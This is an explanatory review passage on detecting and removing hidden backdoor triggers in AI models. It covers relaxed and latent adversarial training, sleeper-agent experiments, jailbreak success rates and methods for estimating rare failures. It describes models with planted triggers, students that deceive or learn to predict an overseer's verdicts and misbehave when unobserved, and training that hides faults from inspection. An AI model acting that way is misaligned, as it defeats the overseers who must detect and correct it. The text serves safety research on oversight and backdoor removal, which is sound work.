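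For RSA-2048, the adversary can at least prove that a dangerous input exists, since the factors exist. Hubinger also considers a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so a test that rejects a model only when the adversary can prove that a bad input exists would accept this model.

Ordinary adversarial training can't deal with these cases because it needs real inputs, like the texts that people wrote for Redwood Research's experiment.

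### Multiplying two probabilities

Hubinger assigns both steps of the search to the amplified overseer, a person who can consult copies of the student. In the simplest version, the overseer proposes a pseudo-input on which the student is particularly likely to do something unacceptable, then judges whether the student would do it. If the overseer judges that it would, the student gets a penalty, and training adjusts the student's weights to remove the penalty.

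A yes-or-no verdict treats a trigger that will turn up every day the same as one that will probably never occur. Hubinger's fuller version therefore asks the overseer for probabilities. Write α for the description and F for the event that the student acts unacceptably. For an input drawn from deployment, the penalty is

P(α) × P(F | α)

where P(α) is the chance that the input fits the description, and P(F | α) is the chance that the student fails on an input that fits.

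Suppose the description is "an invoice from 2030 that names a new bank account". The overseer expects 1% of the documents in deployment to fit it. After studying the student's internals, the overseer judges that the student would wrongly pay one in 1,000 of them. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to about 10,000 wrong payments in a billion uses.

For the RSA-2048 student, P(F | α) is close to 1 and all the uncertainty is in P(α). If there is a 1% chance that somebody publishes the factors before deployment, and one document in a million would then contain them, P(α) is 10⁻⁸. That averages ten wrong payments in a billion uses, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 1,000. The penalty is the same for this student as for one that reliably makes ten unrelated mistakes, even though a thousand simultaneous failures could be much worse.

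A particular network either fails on a particular input or it doesn't, so it's a little odd to ask for the probability that it fails. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer to price a bet instead. The bet pays $1 if the input fits the description and the student fails on it, and the buyer gets a full refund if the input doesn't fit. A fair price of a tenth of a cent means that P(F | α), the probability of failure given the description, is 0.001.

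In a later overview, Hubinger adds this penalty to the amplification loop. The student then learns both to imitate the overseer and to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Which descriptions to allow

Christiano sets two conditions on pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist. These conditions conflict, because a broader range of pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's task easier and the model's harder.

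An acceptable description would be "a document that contains X", but not "any document that would make the student pay a fraudster", at least if the verdict is yes or no. The second description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, so even a perfectly sound student would seem to fail on it, and no amount of training could change that.

The probabilities partly solve this problem. P(F | α) is still 1 for the fraudster description, but P(α) is the chance that a document makes the student pay a fraudster. For a sound student that chance is tiny, so the penalty is tiny too. Hubinger therefore thinks there is less need to restrict the descriptions. But the overseer has to estimate the student's overall failure rate, which is what the developers wanted to know in the first place. Hubinger points out that if the adversary doesn't put useful information into the description, the overseer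 has to discover it.

The product can also miss part of the risk. The student's true failure rate is

P(F) = P(α) × P(F | α) + P(not α) × P(F | not α)

and the penalty includes only the first term. If the overseer's probabilities are right, the penalty never overstates the risk, but it leaves out every failure that the description doesn't cover.

Hubinger wrote that the product equals the true risk if and only if some allowed description matches the failures exactly. A reader pointed out in the comments that the "only if" is wrong. The description "any document at all" isn't an exact match, but it has P(α) = 1 and gives the true risk. The product equals the true risk exactly when the highest-scoring description covers every failure, even if it also covers harmless inputs.

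Suppose a student has 1,000 unrelated triggers, each causing one failure in 10⁸ uses. A description of one trigger gives a penalty of 10⁻⁸, although the student's total failure rate is 10⁻⁵. Listing all 1,000 triggers would give the right penalty, but the adversary would have to find them all.

If the overseer's probabilities were perfect, a broader description would never score lower than a narrower one it contains, so the adversary might as well always choose "any document at all". Narrow descriptions are useful only because overseers are imperfect and can judge what a student does with invoices from 2030 much more easily than what it does with every document. If the overseer could judge the broadest description reliably, developers could skip the adversary and use an estimate that needs no description.

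### What the overseer has to understand

To estimate P(α), the overseer has to forecast what the student will meet in deployment. Hubinger thinks a rough forecast is enough for most descriptions. P(F | α) is harder to estimate, because the overseer may have no examples to run. For instance, the factors of RSA-2048 are unknown, so nobody can collect documents that contain them and count the student's failures.

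Hubinger is still fairly hopeful. A condition the student can't test for shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions the student can recognise. The overseer can consult copies of the student and should therefore know about those conditions too. This seems optimistic, because a network can respond to a property of its input without being able to report that it does. A person who consults copies of the student may therefore need to read their activations as well as their answers.

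The post lists several things that interpretability tools might have to provide:

- the facts about the world that the student uses, including any that don't appear in its output
- the conditions that affect its decisions most
- its behaviour in situations that nobody can construct
- the goal of any internal search that it carries out

For the RSA-2048 student, that would mean finding the part of the network that multiplies numbers, working out what it compares the product with, and tracing what a match would do, without seeing a match. This is much harder than what was done in the experiments on hidden triggers, many of which relied on prompts that contained the trigger. The student might also carry out the check in a scrambled form, and working out whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation.

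An opaque student shouldn't pass by default. Suppose the overseer can't rule out an unknown trigger, gives it a 1% chance of existing, and guesses that it would affect one document in 10,000. That doubt alone adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk, which is 100 times too high if the target is 10⁻⁸. But a harmless student that is just as opaque would also fail. Hubinger therefore considers it most critical that developers can find a student that is competitive, safe, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a large network.

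A commenter on the post objected that proposing something is usually harder than checking it. The adversary has to propose a dangerous situation in advance, while the student only has to recognise it when it arrives. One reply is that a student deliberately waiting for a particular signal must already represent that signal, so an adversary with good enough tools could read it. This reply doesn't cover a student that would turn harmful only after it had more information or more time to think, because it may not yet represent anything the adversary could find. Hubinger lists this as a separate hard case.

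The overseer also depends on the model it is inspecting. If the student is already harmful, its copies may mislead the person who consults them. Hubinger proposes using an older version that the developers trust. They would estimate how many training steps a new student needs before it could fool the old overseer, and inspect the student before then. If the overseer finds a fault, a binary search over the saved versions can locate where it began. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten inspections, provided the fault stays visible once it appears. The developers then retrain from the last version before the fault began.

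A simpler precaution would work for some triggers. If developers can extract the student's model of its training data, they could use the student only on inputs to which that model assigns high probability. They would then send a document from 2030, or one containing the factors of RSA-2048, straight to the overseer. This only ensures that deployment resembles training, so developers would still need another way to deal with rare failures on familiar inputs.

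### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Relaxed adversarial training is still a proposal, and it requires an overseer that can reason about a network's internals. Researchers can already use a related method, latent adversarial training. It perturbs the network's activations (also called latent representations) directly, so nobody has to find or describe an input.

Changing activations directly avoids the flat gradient that made the search for the invoice student's two-condition trigger fail. An adversary that can change h, the unit that detects the combination, needs neither condition. The disagreement score equals h, so its gradient with respect to h is 1 even when h is zero, and adding 1 to h produces the failure. The same applies to the RSA-2048 student, because the adversary can set the activation that signals a match without knowing the factors.

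Split the network into a first part f, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Run a prompt x through f to get its activations f(x).
2. Find a perturbation δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to give a chosen bad answer.
3. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the network gives the good answer anyway.

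In one implementation, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 gradient steps to find each perturbation δ, then made four updates to the weights. It perturbed the token embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, and kept the length of δ below 6.

This version is "targeted" because developers choose the bad answer. In the untargeted version, the adversary only makes the good answer less likely, which suits developers who don't know what failure to expect. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) found that the untargeted version worked about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

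The limit ε defines a neighbourhood around f(x). If a student behaves well everywhere in the neighbourhood, it also behaves well on any real input whose activations fall inside it, including inputs nobody could have constructed. But training tests only some of the points in the neighbourhood, so it can't guarantee good behaviour at all of them. A trigger may also change the activations by more than ε. In the two-condition example, a limit of 0.5 would halve the highest score the adversary could reach.

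The choice of layer matters too. If the adversary perturbs the network before it computes h, it faces the same flat gradient as a search over inputs. This may partly explain why Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results when they perturbed several layers, and they settled on four, evenly spaced through the network.

### Experiments with latent adversarial training

In the most relevant experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted a keyword that made the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each model on pairs of answers to prefer the harmless one, with or without perturbations. Preference training without perturbations had little effect on some of the backdoors and strengthened the one triggered by "CalatheaOrnata".

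A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Here are the average scores for the other four models.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | Preference training, with trigger | Perturbations added, with trigger | Perturbations added, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
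| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The perturbations made a large difference. In three of the four models, the answers to triggered prompts became safer than the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. But the trigger still reduced the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so the backdoors had not disappeared completely.

Hubinger and others trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training sometimes strengthened the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their own method solves this problem, but their evidence does not fully support the claim, since the five triggers they tested were fixed keywords rather than dates. They also knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to aim at. A developer looking for an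 unknown departure from an overseer would have neither this knowledge nor such examples.

They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When an attacker wrote the beginning of Llama 3 8B's answer, the attack worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations. Attacks using strings found with GCG worked 20%, 4% and 1% of the time, respectively. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%. These results don't show how much of the added resistance came from perturbing the activations, because the training also perturbed the embeddings.

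On Llama 2 7B, the researchers compared their method with adversarial training on real strings constructed by GCG. Training with perturbations did as well or better on all but one measure and took over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Some real inputs still drew harmful answers. When the researchers tested their Llama 3 model by hand, it would explain how to make a weapon if they presented the question as history homework.

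Another experiment suggests that latent adversarial training mostly weakens unwanted abilities rather than removing them. The researchers trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them on two of the forgotten examples, up to 20 times. This recovered about 75% of the lost performance in models trained without perturbations, and about 60% in models trained with them. If a backdoor survives in the same way, a little further training might bring it back, which would be a problem for the amplification loop because it retrains the student in every round.

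Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and found that the results depended heavily on the training data, the layers and the size of the perturbation. By 2026, the method had become a standard comparison and starting point for other work. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares its own defence with it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) builds on it to make adversarial training more efficient. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from a personality questionnaire, training the model to disagree with undesirable statements while the adversary pushes it to agree. This continued use suggests that the method is practical, but resisting jailbreaks is different from removing a trigger that nobody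 knows about.

### Activations that no input produces

Most perturbed activations don't correspond to any input. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible texts of 12 tokens. A layer that holds 4,096 numbers per token represents each text with 49,152 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁴⁷⁹⁶ possible activations, so almost none of them could come from a text of that length.

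Some of the training is therefore wasted on situations that can't arise. This might explain part of the drop on the general knowledge test, since a student with limited capacity has to lose some other ability to behave well in impossible states.

A more serious problem is that the overseer has no input to judge. When a search constructs an invoice, the developers can show it to the overseer and ask whether to pay, but they can't do that with a list of 49,152 numbers. Latent adversarial training instead assumes that the right answer to the original prompt is still right after the perturbation, which can be false. Suppose a student correctly refuses to pay an invoice because the bank account is new. The perturbation might make the activations look as if the account had been on file for years, and then paying could be correct. Training the student to refuse anyway would teach it to ignore evidence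 about the account.

A smaller ε makes this less likely but also excludes more real triggers. Developers have no obvious way to choose ε for an unknown trigger, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values.

The perturbation may also turn a useful ability into a harmful one. A student that checks invoices well might predict what a fraudster would do to recognise fraud. An adversary that can change the student's activations could connect that prediction to the student's own decision and make it act like the fraudster. This wouldn't show that the student has a trigger, because a good student without one needs the same knowledge.

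Even when training succeeds, developers don't learn what the trigger was. To turn a perturbation into a pseudo-input, someone would have to work out which property of a document it represents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a single perturbation that works across many prompts would be easier to interpret than a different one for each prompt. If so, developers could describe the property to the overseer and ask how often it would occur in deployment. The answer would supply P(α), which latent adversarial training lacks.

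### Training against the check

Relaxed adversarial training uses the overseer's inspection as a training signal. Gradient descent can lower the student's penalty either by removing the fault or by changing the student so that the overseer no longer notices it. A commenter on Hubinger's post worried that this trains a model to look acceptable, which would make any remaining bad behaviour harder to detect.

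Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate students have a dangerous trigger, and the overseer's tools can detect 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, ten of the remaining 910 students are dangerous, or 1.1%. Suppose they instead train the 90 until the tools find nothing. If half lose the trigger and half lose only its visible signs, 55 of the 1,000 students are still dangerous, or 5.5%, and the tools can't detect any of them. That is fewer dangerous students than at the start, but a clean inspection is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the developers had discarded the 90.

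The argument depends on the proportion that would hide the fault, which is unknown. If only one in 100 did, training faulty students would be almost as good as discarding them and would leave about 11 dangerous ones.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar distinction. A model is more likely to exploit a checker if it is trained on the checker's output or understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the model's training goal has little to do with the checker's output, as when developers use an interpretability tool only to inspect the model.

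Hubinger replied to the commenter that the check only has to work before the student becomes deceptive, so that deception never develops. At that stage, the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the check. He thinks researchers can solve that. He also hopes to use the check to enforce a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia. A myopic student chooses the answer that most closely matches a fixed standard, such as what the overseer would say, regardless of what that answer would lead to.

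This is also why Hubinger thinks inspecting only the finished model is unlikely to be enough. A deceptive model could try to trick the inspectors, and tools that withstand this may be very hard to build. If he is right, saving the check until the end of training may be too late, but using it during training makes it less trustworthy.

The reply is reasonable, but it requires the overseer to inspect the student often enough to act before deception begins, and nobody knows when that would be. Distillation also often starts from an existing model, which might already be deceptive. Overfitting is dangerous even without deception, since a fault that training hides by accident can do as much harm as one that a model hides on purpose.

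A student may also learn to predict the overseer's verdicts, since those verdicts determine its penalty. Hubinger worries that it could then misbehave only when it expects the overseer not to object. He suggests recording how this part of the student developed, so that the overseer can check whether it formed in order to evade objections. Checks on activations can be defeated, so even a careful inspection of the finished student may not show this.

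Developers can keep some tools out of training and use them only for a final inspection, but this protection weakens with each retry. Suppose their training process always produces a dangerous student, and the inspection misses 10% of them. If the developers discard each student that fails and train another, up to 20 students in total, there is an 88% chance that a dangerous one passes. This is a good reason to follow Christiano's advice about near misses and change the process that produced the dangerous student before training another.

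## Estimating the chance of a departure without finding one

Developers would not need the adversary in relaxed adversarial training if they could calculate how often the student fails across all inputs. Low probability estimation is an attempt to calculate this for events too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size.

Wu and Hilton define the problem for a model M, an input distribution D and a property C, which is 1 if the model's output has the property and 0 if not. The task is to estimate

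Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

For a student S, the relevant property is that the overseer would reject the answer, which depends on the input as well as the output. The quantity to estimate is therefore

P = Pr_{x∼D}[C(x, S(x)) = 1]

Developers can estimate P without learning which inputs cause the departures.

A program has to be able to evaluate C, so a learned model must stand in for a human overseer. Wu and Hilton point out that C can still be quite loosely defined. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. But the learned model's mistakes limit how small an estimate can be and still be useful. If the model wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, even a perfect student will appear to fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, which would hide a true failure rate of 10⁻⁸.

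Developers also have to choose the input distribution D. To detect a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest making D broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability. If one document in a million is dated 2030, a student that always misbehaves on such documents has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶. Developers can detect this only if accidental failures are much rarer, so they have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the student would practically never cause one by accident.

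### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes how inputs are drawn so that the rare event becomes common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose the invoice student pays wrongly exactly when a document has "2030" at one particular token position and "new" at another. Each occurs in one document in 1,000, independently of the other, so the student fails on one document in a million.

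The developers instead generate documents in which each of the two tokens appears half the time. About a quarter of the documents now contain both, and the student fails on all of these. To correct for having made them common, the program gives each failure a weight, its original probability divided by its new one:

(1/1000 × 1/1000) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

Documents on which the student behaves well count as zero. The average over all documents is therefore ¼ × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is the true failure rate. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, the general rule is

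P = E_{x∼q}[C(x, S(x)) × p(x)/q(x)]

With 1,000 documents from the new distribution, the estimate would typically be off by about 5%. Random sampling would need about 330 million documents to be as accurate.

The rule gives the right answer on average for any q that can produce every failing input, but a poor choice of q can still make the estimate wrong nearly every time. Suppose the student also fails on a second, equally rare pair of tokens that the developers don't know about. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The new distribution produces the second pair only about once in four million documents, so a test of 1,000 documents will almost always give an estimate of one in a million, with no sign that half the risk is missing. In about one in 4,000 such tests, the second pair will appear and the estimate will jump to about 0.4%, about 2,000 times the true rate.

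### Choosing what to sample

In practice, nobody knows the trigger tokens in advance, so a program has to find a good q. Wu and Hilton tested two ways to find one. In their tests, the rare event is that a language model's most probable next token is a particular target token t.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses the same gradients that rank replacement tokens in a search such as GCG, averaged over many inputs. If sᵢ(x) is the average estimated effect of token x at position i on the target's logit, the new probability is

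qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. When T is 1, a token with an original probability of 0.1% and a score of 5 rises to about 13% if every other token scores 0. The scores depend on the inputs used to compute them, so the program alternates between drawing a batch of inputs from the current q and updating the scores.

ITGIS can't represent a trigger that depends on how tokens combine. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore samples whole inputs from q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. There are too many inputs to list with their probabilities, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. At each step it uses the gradient to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q. It discards the early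 steps, which still depend on where the walk began.

Both methods still have to find inputs that produce the target. If they find none, the estimate is zero, and developers can't tell whether the event is impossible or the search failed.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that need no example of the rare event. Both fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then use it to estimate how often the target token would have the highest logit.

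The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap falls to zero, six standard deviations below its average. Under a Gaussian distribution, this happens about once in a billion inputs. The tested version adjusts this formula slightly to fit the data. GLD can fail because a distribution that looks Gaussian near its middle can have very different tails.

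Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) extracts more information from the same runs. It takes the activations just before the model computes its logits and splits them into two parts: a, the component along one chosen direction, and b, everything else. It then combines the a from every run with the b from every run. With n runs, this gives n² combinations, and the estimate is the proportion of them in which the target token would have the highest logit.

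For example, suppose the target wins only when a and b are both high, and each is high in ten of 1,000 runs. If they are independent, both will be high in about one run in 10,000, so the developers probably won't see this happen in their 1,000 runs. But pairing every a with every b gives a million combinations, and both are high in 10 × 10 = 100 of them, which gives the correct probability of one in 10,000. In the experiment, 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion combinations. The program can count the wins quickly because, for each b, the values of a that produce a win form a single interval.

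How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. If a alone determines whether the target wins, recombining doesn't help, because it produces no new values of a. Wu and Hilton calculate the gain for a simple case where both parts are Gaussian. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, QLD would need about 100 million runs if only a matters, 10,000 if the parts matter equally, and 28,000 if b counts twice as much as a. To choose the direction for a, they rescale the activations so that every direction varies equally, then find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the target win.

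QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose each is high in 1% of runs, and whenever a is high, b is either very high or very low, with equal chance. Then a and b can be uncorrelated even though both are high in 0.5% of runs. QLD would estimate 1% × 1% = 0.01%, which is 50 times too low. If b is instead always near its average when a is high, the two are never high together, but QLD would still estimate 0.01%.

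More runs can't correct this error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs than its normal budget, its results improved at first, then levelled off while still worse than importance sampling's.

### How the four methods compared

The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, each drawn independently, so the English inputs were common words in random order. The researchers used only four of the distributions during development, to avoid tailoring the methods to the test.

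For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure how often it produced each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

The researchers scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss depends only on the ratio p/q and is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. The average losses are below, with random sampling represented by the best constant guess.

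| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, while GLD barely improved on a constant estimate. ITGIS was more accurate on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. The estimates were still rough. The lowest loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, which corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high.

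These scores also make the methods look better than they would be in use. The methods often gave an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. Developers with a real student wouldn't know those probabilities. They could perhaps fit the formula to more common failures, but it might not hold for rare ones.

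Importance sampling may not succeed when triggers are hard to find. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the hashes behave like random numbers. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a model that misbehaves when the hash begins with 80 zero bits. Anyone who recognises SHA-256 in the weights can estimate the chance of misbehaviour at 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵, without finding such an input.

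Developers could also train the student to reduce the estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the student trains on the failures that the search finds. With QLD, gradient descent could reduce the estimated risk even if nobody had seen a failure. But QLD is accurate only when a and b are independent, so training might lower the estimate by making them dependent while the student fails as often as before. Training against an overseer's inspection carries the same danger.

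### Approaching the rare event in stages

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to break it into a series of larger ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do this inside the network, using the same models and input distributions as Wu and Hilton. They score each set of final-layer activations by how far the target's logit is above the highest of the other logits. The score is usually well below zero, and the target wins when it reaches zero. The program works as follows:

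1. Record activations on ordinary inputs and draw 2,000 of them.
2. Set a threshold that 40% of the 2,000 exceed. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a higher threshold each time, until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the proportions that passed each threshold. If 40% pass each of 15 thresholds, the estimate is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. Eight more thresholds with the same pass rate would bring it below one in a billion.

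The random steps have to keep the activations realistic, because with unrealistic ones the program could reach any score. It therefore fits a distribution to ordinary activations and is less likely to accept steps towards improbable ones. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which made severe underestimates much rarer. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate (8%) was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% of estimates when a Gaussian was used.

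This method partly shares QLD's problem, because its fitted distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent. When Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a distribution that allowed extreme values to occur together, the severe underestimate in the hexadecimal test disappeared. The program may also, as in latent adversarial training, reach activations that no text could produce, and these activations can distort the estimate of how often the student fails on real documents.

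The staged method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target. Developers who want to check thousands of possible bad outputs might therefore use QLD first and the staged method only for the most worrying ones.

### The penalty for underestimating

Developers may release a dangerous student if the estimate is too low, or discard a safe one if it is too high. Parulekar and Liu score the methods with an adjustable loss that can treat these errors equally or differently. In the equal setting, the loss is about 59 for an estimate that is 1,000 times too low or 1,000 times too high. In another setting, it is about 990 for the underestimate and about 6 for the overestimate. This setting is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, but with a large finite penalty for estimates of zero.

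| Method | Equal penalties (1 / 2 / 4 layers) | Heavier penalty for underestimates (1 / 2 / 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Staged method | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, the staged method does better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. QLD does clearly better when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

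Importance sampling comes last in both settings, though it came first in the earlier comparison. This is probably mainly because Parulekar and Liu did not adjust the estimates using known probabilities, so ITGIS and MHIS received the full penalty for returning zero. They also corrected a small error in QLD's code, which improved its results. The new ranking seems more relevant to developers, who would have no known probabilities to adjust with. But the exact scores for importance sampling depend heavily on the size of the penalty the researchers chose for estimates of zero.

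QLD can also underestimate, so its tendency to overestimate doesn't reliably make it the safer choice for a student that could cause a catastrophe. On the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, its average loss in the second setting was about 14,600. Overestimates can't explain a loss that large, because even estimating a one-in-a-billion event at 100% would give a loss of only about 20. QLD must have badly underestimated at least some of those tokens.

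The true probabilities of tokens this rare are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, the staged method no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties, but it kept its advantage on tokens that had appeared 50 to 200 times.

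### Calculating the distribution of activations

These methods all run the model on sampled inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead aim for a mechanistic estimate, which here means calculating a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternately multiply their activations by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed function, such as max(0, z), to each result.

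Here is a very small example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first layer computes

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

Both have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The network replaces each negative value with zero, producing h₁ and h₂. Each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, by a standard formula. If the output is y = h₁ + h₂, its mean is 0.80 and its variance is 0.68.

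If we treat y as a Gaussian with this mean and variance, we estimate that it exceeds 4 about one time in 19,000. The true figure is about one in 420. The Gaussian estimate is too low because h₁ and h₂ can't fall below zero but can be very large, which gives y a long upper tail. The third cumulant captures this lopsidedness, which the mean and variance miss. Adding the main correction from the third cumulant raises the estimate to about one in 1,600, which is still too low but much closer.

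Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the means from μ to Wμ and the covariances from Σ to WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. Applying max(0, z) is harder because the new cumulants depend on the whole distribution. The program treats each z as Gaussian and calculates its new mean and variance exactly under that assumption. It multiplies the covariance of each pair of neurons by the average slope of max(0, z) for both neurons, which for each neuron is the chance that z is positive. If two neurons have mean 0 and a covariance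 of 0.2, the new covariance is about 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 0.05. Versions that track higher cumulants add corrections.

The program can only track cumulants up to some order, because their number grows quickly with the order. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 entries in its covariance matrix and nearly 17 million third-order entries. Many of these entries are duplicates, because of symmetry, and Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants.

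In a wide network with random weights, leaving out the higher cumulants adds little error. Each neuron sums many small and mostly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian and its higher cumulants are small. For a fixed depth, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions, the compact version eventually needs about 1/n as much computation as random sampling to reach the same small error.

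Experiments with max(0, z) agree with the theory for shallow networks. At width 256, the better versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than random sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, they were worse than sampling when the program tracked fourth-order cumulants, because errors grow as they pass through more layers. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, some of which the current program does inefficiently, so the advantage in running time is smaller.

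### Rare outputs of a random network

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last function in the network with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

With that many samples, an event starts to be hard to observe when its probability falls below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or roughly two in a million, where 5,695 samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing an example. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

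One alternative used random samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the final step, then extrapolated in the same way. It did worse, so part of the benefit came from calculating the cumulants from the weights. Extrapolating from only the mean and variance, which is close to GLD, did even worse.

### Distilling a teacher without samples

The method can also measure how far a student is from its teacher. Wu and colleagues combined two networks into one by placing their weights side by side and giving both the same input. Propagating the means and covariances through the combined network gives the average squared difference between a teacher output A and a student output B:

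E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

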